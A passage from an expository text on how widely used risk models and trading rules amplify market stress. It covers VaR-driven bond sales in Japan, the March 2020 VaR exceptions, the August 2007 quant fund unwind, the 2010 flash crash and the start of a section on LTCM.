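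But Hattori questions whether the banks' VaR rose. The banks also owned shares, which rose in price as bonds fell. The VaR of their bonds alone must have risen, but the VaR of their whole portfolios may have fallen because gains on shares offset losses on bonds. The usual explanation therefore works best if banks set separate limits for their bond traders.

There are several rival explanations. Many institutions had stop-loss rules, which would cause similar feedback without any VaR model. Investors may also have stopped expecting the Bank of Japan to support bond prices. US yields rose in June and July too, and economists at the Bank of Japan, whose work Hattori cites, found a strong link between the two markets during that first jump. The link weakened during the second jump, in late August and September. The economists thought this jump probably had Japanese causes, including banks' efforts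 to protect themselves against rising yields and changing expectations about the central bank's policy. The case for a VaR spiral is therefore stronger for the second jump, though VaR was probably not the only cause even then.

The ten-year yield jumped again in the spring of 2013, though by less, from about 0.4% to 0.9%. Hattori writes that quite a few investors reduced their positions because their VaR had risen. That makes it more plausible that VaR limits also caused sales in 2003, but it does not show how much those sales moved yields.

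### March 2020

Supervisors had better records when the pandemic hit markets in March 2020. A bank's daily loss should exceed its 99% one-day VaR less than once a quarter. Abboud and colleagues at the Federal Reserve counted 57 of these exceptions at nine of the most important US banks in the first quarter of 2020, an average of 6.3 per bank. The banks' existing positions lost $6.3 billion on those days. Most of the exceptions came within a few weeks, so banks whose results had looked fairly independent before 2008 could still suffer extreme losses together.

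The banks' models were not unusually bad. Abboud and colleagues tested several standard VaR models on a simple mix of shares, government bonds and corporate bonds. Each model had between 6 and 11 exceptions in the quarter.

They also estimated how strongly volatility responds to the latest day's price move, which 1 − λ represents in the RiskMetrics formula. Their estimate rose from 0.29 before the turmoil to 0.39 afterwards. The rise could be a sign of endogenous risk, but a fast-spreading pandemic could have the same effect, and the estimates are so imprecise that the difference might be chance.

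The capital rule could have added to the pressure. It multiplied a bank's VaR by 3 if the bank had four or fewer exceptions in the past 250 trading days, by 3.5 if it had six, and by 4 if it had ten or more. A bank that went from four exceptions to six would have needed about 17% more capital for the same VaR, and VaR was rising too. *IQ in Brief Trading Book Capital* (2020), published by ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade association, reports that the risk-weighted assets used to set banks' capital for market risk rose by 22% that quarter, partly because of exceptions.

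US regulators first capped each bank's multiplier at its end-2019 value, and later excluded every exception from March 6 to March 27. The cap reduced required capital by about $3.3 billion, or 9%. According to BIS's *Early lessons from the Covid-19 pandemic on the Basel reforms*, supervisors in several other countries also let banks disregard exceptions or offset the extra capital. Some let banks exclude the latest 12 months when choosing the stress period for another part of the calculation, so that the same turmoil would not count twice.

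The regulators softened the rule because they feared that banks would otherwise trade and lend less, so nobody can observe what the full rule would have done. Under the softened rule, the largest banks traded more in March 2020, and their profits on new positions more than covered the losses on existing ones. This is evidence that rising VaR did not drive them out of the market. But trading volume does not show how much they were willing to hold. In 1987, the locals in Chicago also traded heavily while keeping very little of what they bought.

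Clearinghouses also demanded more cash that month. Besides initial margin, they collect variation margin, which covers losses that have already happened. BIS's *BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO finalise analysis of margining practices during the March 2020 market turmoil* puts the largest daily call for variation margin at $140 billion, on March 9, and the rise in initial margin over the month at about $300 billion. The Basel Committee's case studies suggest that margin payments were the biggest drain on cash for the largest US banks in the first half of March.

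Initial margin on derivatives that do not go through a clearinghouse stayed fairly stable, according to BIS's *Review of margining practices*. This suggests that how lenders and clearinghouses set margin matters, as well as the size of the shock. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups of contracts differ and some of the $300 billion may reflect larger positions.

There is clearer evidence that margin calls cause selling than that VaR limits do, because traders cannot ignore a margin call. But a trader with enough cash can pay without selling anything. In 2022, many British pension funds had to sell assets to pay.

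### From forced sales to prices

Large sales generally lower prices, so sales forced by VaR limits should too. It is harder to show that these sales were large enough to explain the price swings blamed on them.

*Liquidity and Leverage* (Adrian and Shin, 2007) found that changes in dealers' repos (short-term loans secured by their assets) helped forecast changes in the VIX, an index of how volatile options traders expect US shares to be. Dealers who repay these loans usually have to reduce their assets, so this fits the theory that their sales make markets more volatile. But dealers may have borrowed less because they expected trouble, in which case volatility would have risen anyway.

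A better test would identify the sales that VaR limits forced and compare the prices of those assets with those of similar assets that no bank had to sell. The Brady task force had records of who sold index futures in 1987 and when, but the VaR studies described here have no comparable records. Banks keep most of their internal limits private, and a sale to meet a limit looks the same in market data as any other sale.

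## The August 2007 losses of quantitative funds and the assumption of independent strategies

In August 2007, some of the most consistently profitable computer-driven hedge funds lost between 5% and 30% of their value within days. Hedge funds reveal even less about their trading than banks do, so outsiders could not see what these funds had bought or sold. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, therefore simulated a simple trading rule on real share prices and looked for days when its returns were unusual.

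### Betting on the difference between shares

Most of the funds that lost money were market-neutral, which means they tried to profit whether the market rose or fell. A model ranks hundreds or thousands of shares, and the fund buys those near the top and shorts those near the bottom, in equal amounts. If every share falls by 3%, a fund with $100 million on each side loses $3 million on the shares it owns and gains $3 million on those it has shorted. The fund makes money only if the shares it owns do better than those it has shorted.

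The difference is usually small, so funds borrow to enlarge it. Their leverage is the sum of their long and short positions divided by their own capital. A fund with $100 million of capital behind the positions above has a leverage of 2, and a profit of $2 million is a 2% return. Some securities firms could hold the same positions with $25 million of capital, a leverage of 8. A gain or loss of $2 million is then 8% of capital.

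Borrowing this much looks safe only if the fund's many small bets rarely fail together. Gains and losses from bets on hundreds of unrelated companies should largely offset each other, and past prices suggested that they did. But those prices could not show what would happen if other funds had made the same bets and all needed to close them at once.

### A rule that stands in for the funds

Khandani and Lo's rule buys yesterday's losers and shorts yesterday's winners. The weight of share *i* is

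wᵢ = −(Rᵢ − Rₘ) / N

where Rᵢ is the share's return yesterday, Rₘ the average return of all the shares, and N the number of shares. A positive weight means buy and a negative one means short. Suppose there are three shares and $100 to place on each side:

| Share | Yesterday's return | Weight (%) | Position | Today's return | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4% | −1.33 | Short $100 | −1% | $1.00 |
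| B | −1% | +0.33 | Buy $25 | +0.4% | $0.10 |
| C | −3% | +1.00 | Buy $75 | +1% | $0.75 |

Here each share reverses part of yesterday's move, and the rule earns $1.85. If each share had instead moved by the same amount in yesterday's direction, the rule would have lost $1.85.

Such reversals are common because many one-day moves come from someone in a hurry to trade. A fund that buys from a hurried seller supplies liquidity and profits when the price recovers, much as a market maker does. The rule loses money when many prices keep moving the same way, as they would if someone were selling a large portfolio piece by piece. Khandani and Lo could therefore use it to detect large liquidations.

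On ordinary days, the rule's users buy after prices fall, which gives it a negative feedback factor. Khandani and Lo suggest that the growth of such trading helped make US shares less volatile, and that funds then used the low volatility to justify more borrowing. The strategy could therefore steady the market for years while making its users more likely to become forced sellers.

### Falling returns and rising leverage

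The rule became steadily less profitable. Khandani and Lo calculated how much leverage a fund would have needed each year to earn what the rule had earned in 1998 with a leverage of 2:

| Year | Average daily return at a leverage of 2 | Leverage needed to match 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 0.57% | 2.0 |
| 2000 | 0.44% | 2.6 |
| 2002 | 0.45% | 2.5 |
| 2004 | 0.37% | 3.0 |
| 2005 | 0.26% | 4.4 |
| 2006 | 0.15% | 7.8 |
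| 2007 (to August) | 0.13% | 9.0 |

The returns ignore trading costs, so no real fund earned them. The last column is inferred from those returns, not from records of what funds borrowed, but it fits the incentives of managers whose investors had come to expect a certain return.

Competition was one likely reason for the decline in the strategy's returns. Funds of this general type in one commercial database managed more than $160 billion at the start of 2007, and the average fund had grown from $62 million in January 1994 to $229 million in July 2007. Better trading technology and calmer markets would also have reduced the profit from supplying liquidity, so a manager could not tell from falling returns alone how crowded the strategy had become.

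### Why separate funds held similar positions

Managers could end up with similar portfolios without talking to each other. Khandani and Lo point out that managers searched the same historical data and found the same patterns in it. For example, shares that were cheap relative to a company's assets had tended to do well, as had shares that had risen over the previous six months. Many managers also used the same few commercial programs to measure risk and build portfolios, which tended to give them the same exposures.

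Newer funds known as "130/30" funds added to the overlap. Such a fund with $100 million holds $130 million of shares and shorts another $30 million. Merrill Lynch estimated that these funds had about $75 billion by 2007. Their reasons for shorting a share were likely to lead a hedge fund to short it too.

Funds that share a strategy can lose money together even if the strategy is sound. Khandani and Lo imagine a popular strategy of buying every share with an odd identification number and shorting every share with an even one. If one large fund closes its positions quickly, it sells the odd shares and buys back the even ones, so all the other funds that follow the strategy lose money.

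### The week of August 6

With a leverage of 8, which is roughly what the table gives for 2006, the simulated rule lost more than a quarter of its capital in three days:

| Day | Rule at a leverage of 2 | Rule at a leverage of 8 | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mon., Aug. 6 | +0.50% | +2.01% | +2.42% |
| Tue., Aug. 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% | +0.62% |
| Wed., Aug. 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% | +1.44% |
| Thu., Aug. 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% | −2.95% |
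| Fri., Aug. 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% | +0.04% |

Real funds reported losses of a similar size. Khandani and Lo cite *Wall Street Journal* articles reporting that a key Renaissance Technologies fund had lost 8.7% so far that month, a Highbridge fund 18% by August 8, and a Goldman Sachs fund more than 30% in a week. Goldman's chief financial officer spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If returns followed a bell curve, even one such move would almost never happen. Khandani and Lo concluded that either extreme returns are far more common than a bell curve implies, or volatility changes over time and occasionally jumps.

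Friday's rebound helped only the funds that still held their positions. A fund that began the week with $100 and followed the rule at a leverage of 8 throughout would have had about $76 on Thursday evening and $94 on Friday. If it had halved its positions on Thursday evening, it would have ended the week with $85. Cutting risk after a loss was prudent for each fund, but it made the losses permanent, and the sales probably hurt the other funds.

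### The unwind hypothesis

Khandani and Lo proposed that someone had closed, or "unwound", one or more large market-neutral portfolios in a hurry. Because they had no access to funds' holdings, their case is a chain of inferences:

1. The rule lost heavily on August 7 and 8, although US shares as a whole rose and other major markets were calm. The market returns are real, but the losses come from a simulation.
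2. Many individual shares must therefore have kept moving in the same direction. With no obvious news to explain this, the likely cause was a large trader closing positions. Since the overall market rose, that trader was probably buying back shorted shares as well as selling. This step is an interpretation of the simulation.
3. The speed suggests that the trader had little choice. A firm with losses on mortgage investments may have needed cash and sold what it could sell quickly. July's results would have become clear to managers at about this time. No direct evidence supports this step.
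4. Funds with similar positions then lost money and reduced their own, which caused more losses on August 9. Press reports confirm that many such funds lost money, but the similarity of their positions is an inference from their methods.
5. The rebound on August 10 suggests that prices had moved because of the selling and not because companies were worth less. The size of the rebound again comes from the simulation, though it uses actual prices.

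The pattern of losses by company size supports the second step. Khandani and Lo divided the shares into ten groups by company size. From August 7 to 9, at a leverage of 2, the rule lost 9.3% in the fourth-smallest group and 3.5% in the largest, but gained 2.5% in the smallest. Large funds had good reason to concentrate on mid-sized companies, because the smallest were hard to trade in large amounts and the largest offered little profit.

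Khandani and Lo also compared August 2007 with August 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed. Many funds had to sell bonds then too, but the rule made money on most days, and they saw no sign of stress in it. This overstates the contrast a little, since their figures show that the rule lost 1.6% on August 31, 1998 and gained 6.6% the next day. But there was nothing like the three days of losses in 2007. They suggest that in 1998 fewer firms traded both bonds and market-neutral portfolios, the portfolios were smaller, and funds borrowed less.

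### What the record of trades adds

In a follow-up with the same title, Khandani and Lo (2008) used records of about 805 million trades in the shares of 1,500 US companies from July to September 2007. The evidence was still indirect because the records did not identify the traders, but Khandani and Lo could now examine five-minute intervals instead of whole days.

Khandani and Lo built five market-neutral portfolios like those quantitative funds probably held. Three bought shares that looked cheap relative to a company's assets, earnings or cash flow, and two bought shares whose price or earnings had been rising. The portfolios of cheap shares began losing money in early July. These losses could have come from an ordinary change in investors' preferences, so Khandani and Lo also examined trading volume. If funds were closing these portfolios, trading should have been unusually heavy in the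 shares ranked very high or very low. By early August, the five rankings explained more than 10% of the differences in trading activity between companies. Before July, they had not explained more than 5% on any day that year.

The five-minute prices pointed to two unwinds. One began at about 10:45 on the morning of August 1 and ended by 11:30. The other lasted from the market's opening on August 6 until about 1:00 p.m., with the heaviest pressure on some financial stocks. The earlier paper had dated the start of the trouble to August 7 because the daily rule had shown a gain for August 6.

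To study market makers, Khandani and Lo simulated a faster rule. Every five minutes, it bought the tenth of shares that had fallen most in the previous five minutes and shorted the tenth that had risen most. On August 1, the rule earned an average of 0.05% per round. It made small losses on August 6 and 7, then lost 0.19% per round on August 8.

The five rankings explained about as much of the trading on August 8 and 9 as earlier in the week, and only the ranking by past price rises had a noticeably stronger effect. Since losses were much larger on those two days, Khandani and Lo concluded that fewer traders were willing to take the other side. By 2007, hedge funds did much of the market making but had no obligation to stay, and those that had lost money on Monday and Tuesday had a reason to leave. In terms of the feedback factor, the unwind raised *s* and the departure of these funds raised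 *m*, as in the spiral between margin and liquidity. Following the daily rule on August 8 and holding the positions for five days would have earned 8.2% at a leverage of 2, which suggests that traders willing to take the other side had become scarce.

This is the least certain part of the account, because Khandani and Lo had no data on how much capital market makers were using. More selling in shares that the five rankings missed could have produced similar losses. Price impact had also been rising since late July, before market makers supposedly withdrew. Khandani and Lo estimate that a $5,000 trade moved prices 1.5 times as much on July 26 as on July 2, which made it equivalent to a $353,000 trade on the earlier date. The $353,000 figure depends on their assumption that impact grows with the logarithm of the amount traded. Under the square-root law, the equivalent trade would be only about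 $11,000.

### Other explanations

Several managers, worried by the trouble in mortgage markets, may have chosen to reduce their borrowing at the same time without knowing how many others held the same shares. Khandani and Lo accept that they cannot tell whether this happened or one firm was forced to sell. The answer affects who is to blame, but the funds' trades were not independent in either case.

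Another possibility is that the models had stopped working because companies' prospects had changed. This is plausible for July, since cheap shares often belong to companies in financial difficulty, which suffer most when credit is scarce. It is a poor explanation for the second week of August, because share price movements reversed that Friday, and bad news about companies would not normally reverse so quickly.

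Khandani and Lo call their conclusions tentative, and their database, which relies on voluntary reporting, lacked many of the best-known funds. In the 2007 paper, they wrote that some people in the industry already knew what had happened, but a year later they doubted that even those directly involved had seen the whole picture.

There is strong but indirect evidence that similar portfolios were unwound rapidly, and only weak evidence about who started the unwind and why. The episode fits the pattern of a strategy undermined by its own popularity, although the funds shared a family of similar models rather than a single one. Rothman, an analyst whose work Khandani and Lo cite, wrote that risk models had not allowed for quantitative managers "becoming our own asset class, creating our own contagion".

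### Crowding that traders cannot see

Stein argued in *Presidential Address* (2009), a lecture on professional investors and market efficiency, that traders often cannot know how many others hold the same positions. With that knowledge, a manager could have taken smaller positions. Stein was concerned with "unanchored" strategies, which give a trader no clear measure of how much profit is left.

In index arbitrage, everyone can see the gap between futures and share prices and knows when it has closed, but a trader who buys shares because they have been rising has no such gap to watch. When others do the same, the shares rise further and the trader's model rates them as even more attractive.

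Suppose funds could together close $10 billion of a trade without moving prices much. A manager who thinks five funds are in the trade might reasonably take $2 billion. If 20 funds are actually in it and all reason this way, they hold $40 billion. Each manager's calculation is correct except for the number of funds, which none of them can observe.

Stein was also concerned about leverage. A fund that chooses how much to borrow considers its own possible losses, but not the losses that its forced sales would impose on others. The amount that suits each fund can therefore make a severe crash more likely. Better information would not fully solve this. Khandani and Lo observe that even if all managers agreed to borrow less, each would gain by breaking the agreement while the others kept it.

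### How an unwind creates correlation

In *Running for the Exit* (2013), Rama Cont and Lakshithe Wagalath modeled how forced selling affects correlations between assets. In their model, investors withdraw money from a fund after it performs badly, and the fund sells some of everything it owns. These sales make otherwise unrelated assets move together, as do sales by banks to meet a VaR limit.

Suppose two shares move independently, each with a daily volatility of 1%, and a fund's trades add the same movement to both. If the added movement has a volatility of 0.5%, the correlation between the shares rises from 0 to 0.2. If it has a volatility of 1%, the correlation rises to 0.5. A risk model that uses prices from before the selling will not include this increase in its estimates.

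When a market-neutral fund closes its positions, it pushes down the prices of the shares it owned and pushes up the prices of those it had shorted. Another fund with the same positions loses on both sides, however many companies it has spread its money across. A fund that owned both groups in equal amounts would lose little, because its gains would offset its losses. The damage to other funds depends on how far their positions overlap with the ones being closed and how much the trades move each price. This may be why the losses of August 2007 fell so heavily on funds with similar methods while the S&P 500 was rising.

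### Whether crowding predicts crashes

In *Comomentum* (2022), Dong Lou and Christopher Polk looked for a measure of crowding that could warn of its dangers. They studied momentum strategies, which buy shares that have recently risen and short those that have fallen. Their measure was the correlation among the returns of the shares these strategies trade, after removing the effects of industry and other common influences. Momentum strategies tended to do badly after this correlation was high, as one would expect if too many traders had pushed prices too far.

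*Crowding and Tail Risk in Momentum Returns* (2022), by Pedro Barroso, Roger Edelen and Paul Karehnke, used institutions' reported holdings and found instead that more crowding generally went with a lower risk of a crash. They argue that traders who expect others to follow the same strategy will take smaller positions, so crowding need not be dangerous on its own.

The two studies measure different things. Correlated prices may show that traders are already moving together. Reported holdings show who owns a share, but not how much the owners have borrowed or how soon they might have to sell. US holdings reports also omit short positions. Crowding may be dangerous mainly when leverage is high, and outsiders can rarely measure both together.

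Quantitative share-trading funds lost money again in June and July 2025, while US share indexes reached record highs. Press reports attributed the losses to crowded positions and a rally in weak companies that many funds had shorted. The losses built up over weeks instead of days, which makes them harder to interpret than those of 2007. Funds buying back shares they had shorted can drive such a rally, but so can other investors who want to own those shares.

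## The 2010 flash crash and trading volume as a measure of liquidity

Khandani and Lo suspected that market makers had withdrawn in August 2007, but their records did not show who was trading. US regulators could see who traded index futures on May 6, 2010, when share prices fell by 5 to 6% in less than five minutes and recovered most of that loss in the next quarter of an hour. No news explained the fall or the recovery. Staff at the CFTC and the SEC, the futures and securities regulators, released their final report on September 30 (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, 2010). They concluded that one investor's program for selling futures had set off the crash in a market that was already nervous and short of buyers.

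### A program that sold by volume

The joint report described the investor only as a mutual fund company. According to Rooney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, press reports widely identified it as Kansas-based Waddell & Reed. Waddell said it had not intended to disrupt the market.

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote the report's description of the order. The company wanted to protect shares it owned against a fall in price, so it set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which represented about $4.1 billion of stock. Each contract is worth $50 times the S&P 500. Every minute, a computer program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the number traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale went.

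A volume limit normally protects the seller. Heavy trading usually means many investors want to buy and sell, so a sale that is a small share of the total volume should move the price only a little, as the square-root law also implies.

But volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts around, as Chicago's locals did in 1987. Suppose the program sells 1,000 contracts to a fast trader, who sells them to another a second later, and so on until they have changed hands eight times. The exchange records a volume of 8,000, although only 1,000 contracts need a lasting owner. Because of that volume, the program sells another 720 contracts in the next minute, when it would have sold 90 if the first buyer had kept the original 1,000.

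The effect compounds. If other investors trade 20,000 contracts a minute, and each contract from the program changes hands *k* times within the minute, then

next minute's sales = 0.09 × (20,000 + k × this minute's sales)

For low values of *k*, sales eventually settle at a steady rate:

| Times each contract changes hands (k) | Program's sales per minute | Total volume per minute |
|---|---|---|
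| 1 | 2,000 | 22,000 |
| 5 | 3,300 | 36,000 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 71,000 |
| 12 | keep rising | keeps rising |

Investors' demand for futures does not increase from the top of the table to the bottom. The product 0.09 × *k* works like the feedback factor *g*, except that the program responds to volume instead of price. When *k* is above about 11, the product exceeds 1, and sales accelerate until the program has nothing left to sell.

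On May 6, the program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. New York time, an average of 2,700 a minute. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the whole sale took 20 minutes, which implies that the program sold the other 40,000 contracts about twice as fast.

### From futures to single stocks

Investors had worried all day about European government debt, and by mid-afternoon sellers were having trouble finding buyers. When the program started selling futures at 2:32, the buyers included longer-term investors and high-frequency traders, which are firms that use computers to trade very rapidly and rarely hold a position for long. Arbitrageurs also bought futures, and passed some of the selling pressure on to the stock market by selling shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and trades like a share.

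High-frequency traders absorbed the selling for about nine minutes, then spent the next three aggressively selling what they had bought, according to WatersTechnology's summary of the report. They sold about 2,000 contracts, and prices fell much further. For the last minute and a half they mostly traded with each other, while the program responded to the extra volume by selling faster.

The futures price fell nearly 5% in the three and a half minutes before 2:45:28. By then, the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, worth about $57 million. That was less than 1% of the number at the start of the day, and the program still had 40,000 contracts to sell.

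At 2:45:28, the exchange's computers paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. This safeguard takes effect if filling the waiting stop-loss orders would move the price by more than six index points, about half a percent. Traders could enter and cancel orders during the pause but not trade, and the market reopened with an auction like the one that starts each day.

Prices steadied and then rose, although the selling continued. In the 23 minutes after the pause, longer-term sellers sold more than 110,000 contracts, including most of the program's order, and longer-term buyers bought about as many. Few such buyers had entered the market while prices were falling.

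Individual stocks then collapsed too. Many automated traders had safety thresholds that made them hold back after large price movements, and these took effect across the stock market within minutes. Firms that usually fill small investors' orders themselves sent most of those orders to the exchanges instead. With few real orders left, some sales went through at "stub quotes", placeholder prices at which nobody expects to trade.

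Shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 at 2:50, and Apple's shares briefly traded at almost $100,000 (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, *The Flash Crash*, 2016). Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Many of these trades came from small investors' stop-loss orders, which had turned into market orders as prices fell. By 3:08, most prices were close to their levels before the fall.

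### What the trading accounts show

Kirilenko and colleagues had confidential records of every regular trade in the June E-mini contract during market hours from May 3 to May 6, with codes for the buying and selling accounts. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by behavior:

| Class | How they identified it |
|---|---|
| High Frequency Traders | The 16 busiest accounts among those that bought and sold all day while keeping small positions |
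| Market Makers | The other accounts that traded this way, about 190 a day |
| Fundamental Buyers and Sellers | Accounts whose position at the end of the day was at least 15% of their own trading |
| Small Traders | Accounts that traded fewer than ten contracts that day |
| Opportunistic Traders | Everyone else, including many arbitrageurs |

Accounts were classified as High Frequency Traders or Market Makers based on their trading from May 3 to 5, which made it possible to test whether the same accounts behaved differently on May 6.

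Traders exchanged 5.1 million contracts on May 6, compared with an average of 2.4 million on the three days before, according to *The Flash Crash*, a set of slides on the study. The 16 High Frequency Traders accounted for 29% of this volume, or nearly 1.5 million contracts, but together they never held more than about 4,000. Including the Market Makers, the maximum was less than 6,000. The order for 75,000 contracts was only 1.5% of the day's trading, but more than 12 times what these traders were willing to hold.

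Between 2:32 and the pause, Fundamental Sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than Fundamental Buyers bought. Opportunistic Traders bought most of the excess, perhaps because they could limit their risk by selling shares at the same time.

Kirilenko and colleagues compared each group's purchases and sales, second by second, with price movements to see whether its behavior changed during the fall. They found that the relation changed for Market Makers but found no reliable change for High Frequency Traders. This suggests that the fastest futures traders kept trading as usual, holding few contracts for long, rather than panicking or following a special rule for emergencies.

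High Frequency Traders probably did not start the fall, since the pressure came from sellers who wanted a lasting reduction in their positions. But they seem to have made it worse by selling those 2,000 contracts into a market with few buyers. Kirilenko and colleagues also found that High Frequency Traders tended to trade just ahead of price changes. On May 3 to 5, they made 55% of the sales that used up the last buy orders before the best bid dropped, compared with 34% normally. Immediately after the drop, their share was only 15%. In a falling market, trading this way removes the remaining buy orders at each price before slower traders can sell.

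The study's records include completed trades but not canceled orders, so they cannot show who withdrew from the order book or when. The study is also not independent of the official account, because all four authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, and the joint report drew partly on an early version of their analysis.

### Objections to the official account

The exchange's own account, CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010), uses trading volume as an indicator of liquidity. It was published on May 10, long before the regulators' final report. CME reported that E-mini volume, adjusted for contract size, was three to four times SPY's from 2:30 to 3:00, and close to eight times at the peak between 2:45 and 2:50. That peak began seconds before the pause, when the order book was almost empty. Volume could therefore be very high when there were hardly any standing buy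 orders, though much of the peak came after buyers had started to return.

CME Group reports that the E-mini's average mid-morning depth fell by about 27% and then by a further 68% during the market turmoil of spring 2025. When critics called the market illiquid, CME Group replied that much higher volume had traded through the thinner order book. It has a reasonable point that a thin book can refill quickly, but trading volume does not show how many of the buyers kept what they bought.

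The program can also seem too small to have caused the crash. At 2% daily volatility and normal daily volume, the square-root law predicts that selling 75,000 contracts would lower the price by about 0.3%, but the price fell 5% before the program was half finished. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the seller only posted limit orders and waited for others to accept them, which would make it less aggressive than the official account suggests. Menkveld and Yueshen, who had the seller's trading records, found that about half of the orders were limit orders and half were market orders.

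In *The flash crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) argue that the market became fragile because arbitrage between trading venues broke down. Without arbitrage, someone selling futures cannot reach buyers in the stock market. In a summary for INSEAD Knowledge, *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen writes that prices on different venues diverged before the crash, and that the stocks whose prices diverged first also crashed first. At the widest gap, a trader could have bought E-minis for over 1% less than SPY buyers were bidding.

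Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that trading through the breakdown cost the seller between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or 2.4 to 5.6% of the order's value. The seller made most of its sales after the lowest point, when futures were recovering more slowly than SPY. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence for the role of arbitrage "suggestive", which seems right, because a shortage of buyers could have caused both the price gaps and the crash. Their explanation adds to the official one more than it contradicts it. Index arbitrage also failed in 1987, which likewise left futures sellers with too few buyers.

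In 2015, the US government named another suspect in the crash, Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from London. It accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. Sarao allegedly placed large sell orders slightly above the market price, where they made supply look heavy but were unlikely to trade. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, but his plea does not establish that he caused the crash.

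IHS Markit's *A looter, yes. But the cause of the Flash Crash...Noooo* compares Sarao's alleged $170–200 million of orders with the program's $4.1 billion. The comparison is imperfect because spoofing orders influence other traders by being visible. Aldrich and colleagues therefore tested whether such orders affect prices, using millisecond records of the E-mini order book. Sell orders far from the market price did build up in the hour before the crash, as the accusation implies. But on the days they sampled, imbalances that deep in the book had almost no relation to later prices, although the government's experts had found larger effects. Aldrich and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash, but they cannot rule out that some trading programs monitored those orders and stopped trading because of them.

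Aldrich and colleagues think the joint report's explanation fits the data. A comparison with August 9, 2011 somewhat supports the view that a nervous market alone was not enough to cause the crash. The E-mini's price followed a similar path on both afternoons, and its exchange handled a record number of electronic messages on the later date, but the price suddenly collapsed and rebounded only on May 6, 2010.

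They are less sure that the five-second pause ended the fall. Public reports of SPY trades began arriving late at about the time the crash started, and prices recovered soon after the system began marking the late reports as delayed. Traders may have returned because they could trust the data again. The pause came at nearly the same moment, so its effect is hard to isolate. Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit".

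### A disputed early warning

David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara claimed that a measure called VPIN had given warning of the crash. It estimates how one-sided trading is. A computer divides trading into buckets of equal volume, estimates how many contracts in each came from eager buyers and how many from eager sellers, and averages

|buys − sells| / bucket size

over recent buckets. A bucket of 10,000 contracts with 7,000 buys and 3,000 sells scores 0.4, while an even split scores 0. One-sided trading is dangerous for market makers because the other side may know something they don't, and they may stop trading to avoid losses. Easley and his co-authors found abnormally high readings in the hours before the crash.

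Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko disputed this. In their calculations, VPIN peaked after the crash, not before it, and was a poor predictor of volatility. They argued that most of its apparent forecasting power came from a mechanical link with trading volume. If they are right, VPIN would have given traders little information beyond volume itself. The results depend on the method used to classify trades as buys or sells, and Easley and his co-authors did not accept the criticism. One crash would in any case be weak evidence for a warning signal, since a useful one must also avoid false alarms.

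INSEAD Knowledge proposes watching price gaps between trading venues instead, which might give three to ten minutes' warning. That proposal also relies heavily on data from a single day. If many automated traders used the same signal to decide when to leave the market, a false alarm could itself empty the order book.

### What the traders had in common

The selling program is a poor fit for the four conditions under which a model's popularity undermines it. The program assumed that trading volume measures how much the market can absorb, and that assumption failed under stress. But only one investor is known to have used the program that afternoon, so wide adoption did not cause the failure.

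Wide adoption could make such a rule dangerous. If ten funds ran the same program at once, each would count the others' sales as volume, and every contract that one of them sold would make the group sell another 0.9 in the next minute. With twelve funds, the figure would be 1.08, and sales would accelerate even if every buyer kept what it bought. If each contract changed hands three times, four funds would be enough to make sales accelerate. There is no evidence that several funds ran such a program together on May 6.

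Many people treated trading volume as a measure of liquidity, including the exchange and, in 1987, the portfolio insurers who trusted Chicago's busy futures market. This belief can encourage investors to rely too heavily on a market. Unlike portfolio insurance, however, it does not make them all trade at the same moment, so it meets only some of the conditions for a model whose wide use undermined its own assumptions.

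The automated traders' habits are a better example of a practice undermined by its own wide use. A firm that keeps a small position and stops trading when prices move strangely is sensibly protecting itself, and if it is the only one to stop, other firms will trade in its place. But when most of the orders in the book come from firms with similar limits, those firms can all stop within minutes. Their withdrawal raises *m* in the feedback factor, the price fall caused by a given sale, while the program and the stop-loss orders supply the selling. The evidence is strongest for single stocks, where many firms' safety thresholds took effect together, and weaker for futures, where the High Frequency Traders' pattern of trading did not measurably change.

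Even single stocks fit the pattern only partly, because the rule for when to stop trading still worked for the firms that used it. A trader who had already stopped lost little when Accenture traded at one cent. The losses fell on people who had assumed there would be buyers, such as small investors with stop-loss orders. Outside researchers also do not know how similar the firms' thresholds were, because they have not seen the programs and can only infer the similarity from when the firms stopped trading.

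## Four other cases and how well they fit the pattern

The pattern has four conditions: users rely on an assumption about the market, the assumption holds while they are few, they trade the same way under stress, and their trades are large relative to market depth. The flash crash met only some of these conditions. The 2018 collapse of products that bet against volatility and the 2022 British bond crisis fit all four fairly well. The 1998 failure of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management is harder to judge, and the Gaussian copula formula, which many people blamed for the 2008 financial crisis, is mostly a poor fit.

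### Long-Term Capital Management, 1998

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund whose partners included Myron Scholes and Robert Merton, another pioneer of option theory. It bought assets, shorted similar ones that cost more, and waited for the prices to converge. For example, Royal Dutch and Shell split the income of a single oil group in a fixed ratio, but in 1997 Royal Dutch shares cost about 8% more than the split implied. The profit on such trades was small, so the fund borrowed heavily. According to the chapter *Arbitrage* in MacKenzie's *An Engine, Not a Camera*, its leverage in early 1998 was about 27, close to the average for the five biggest investment banks.

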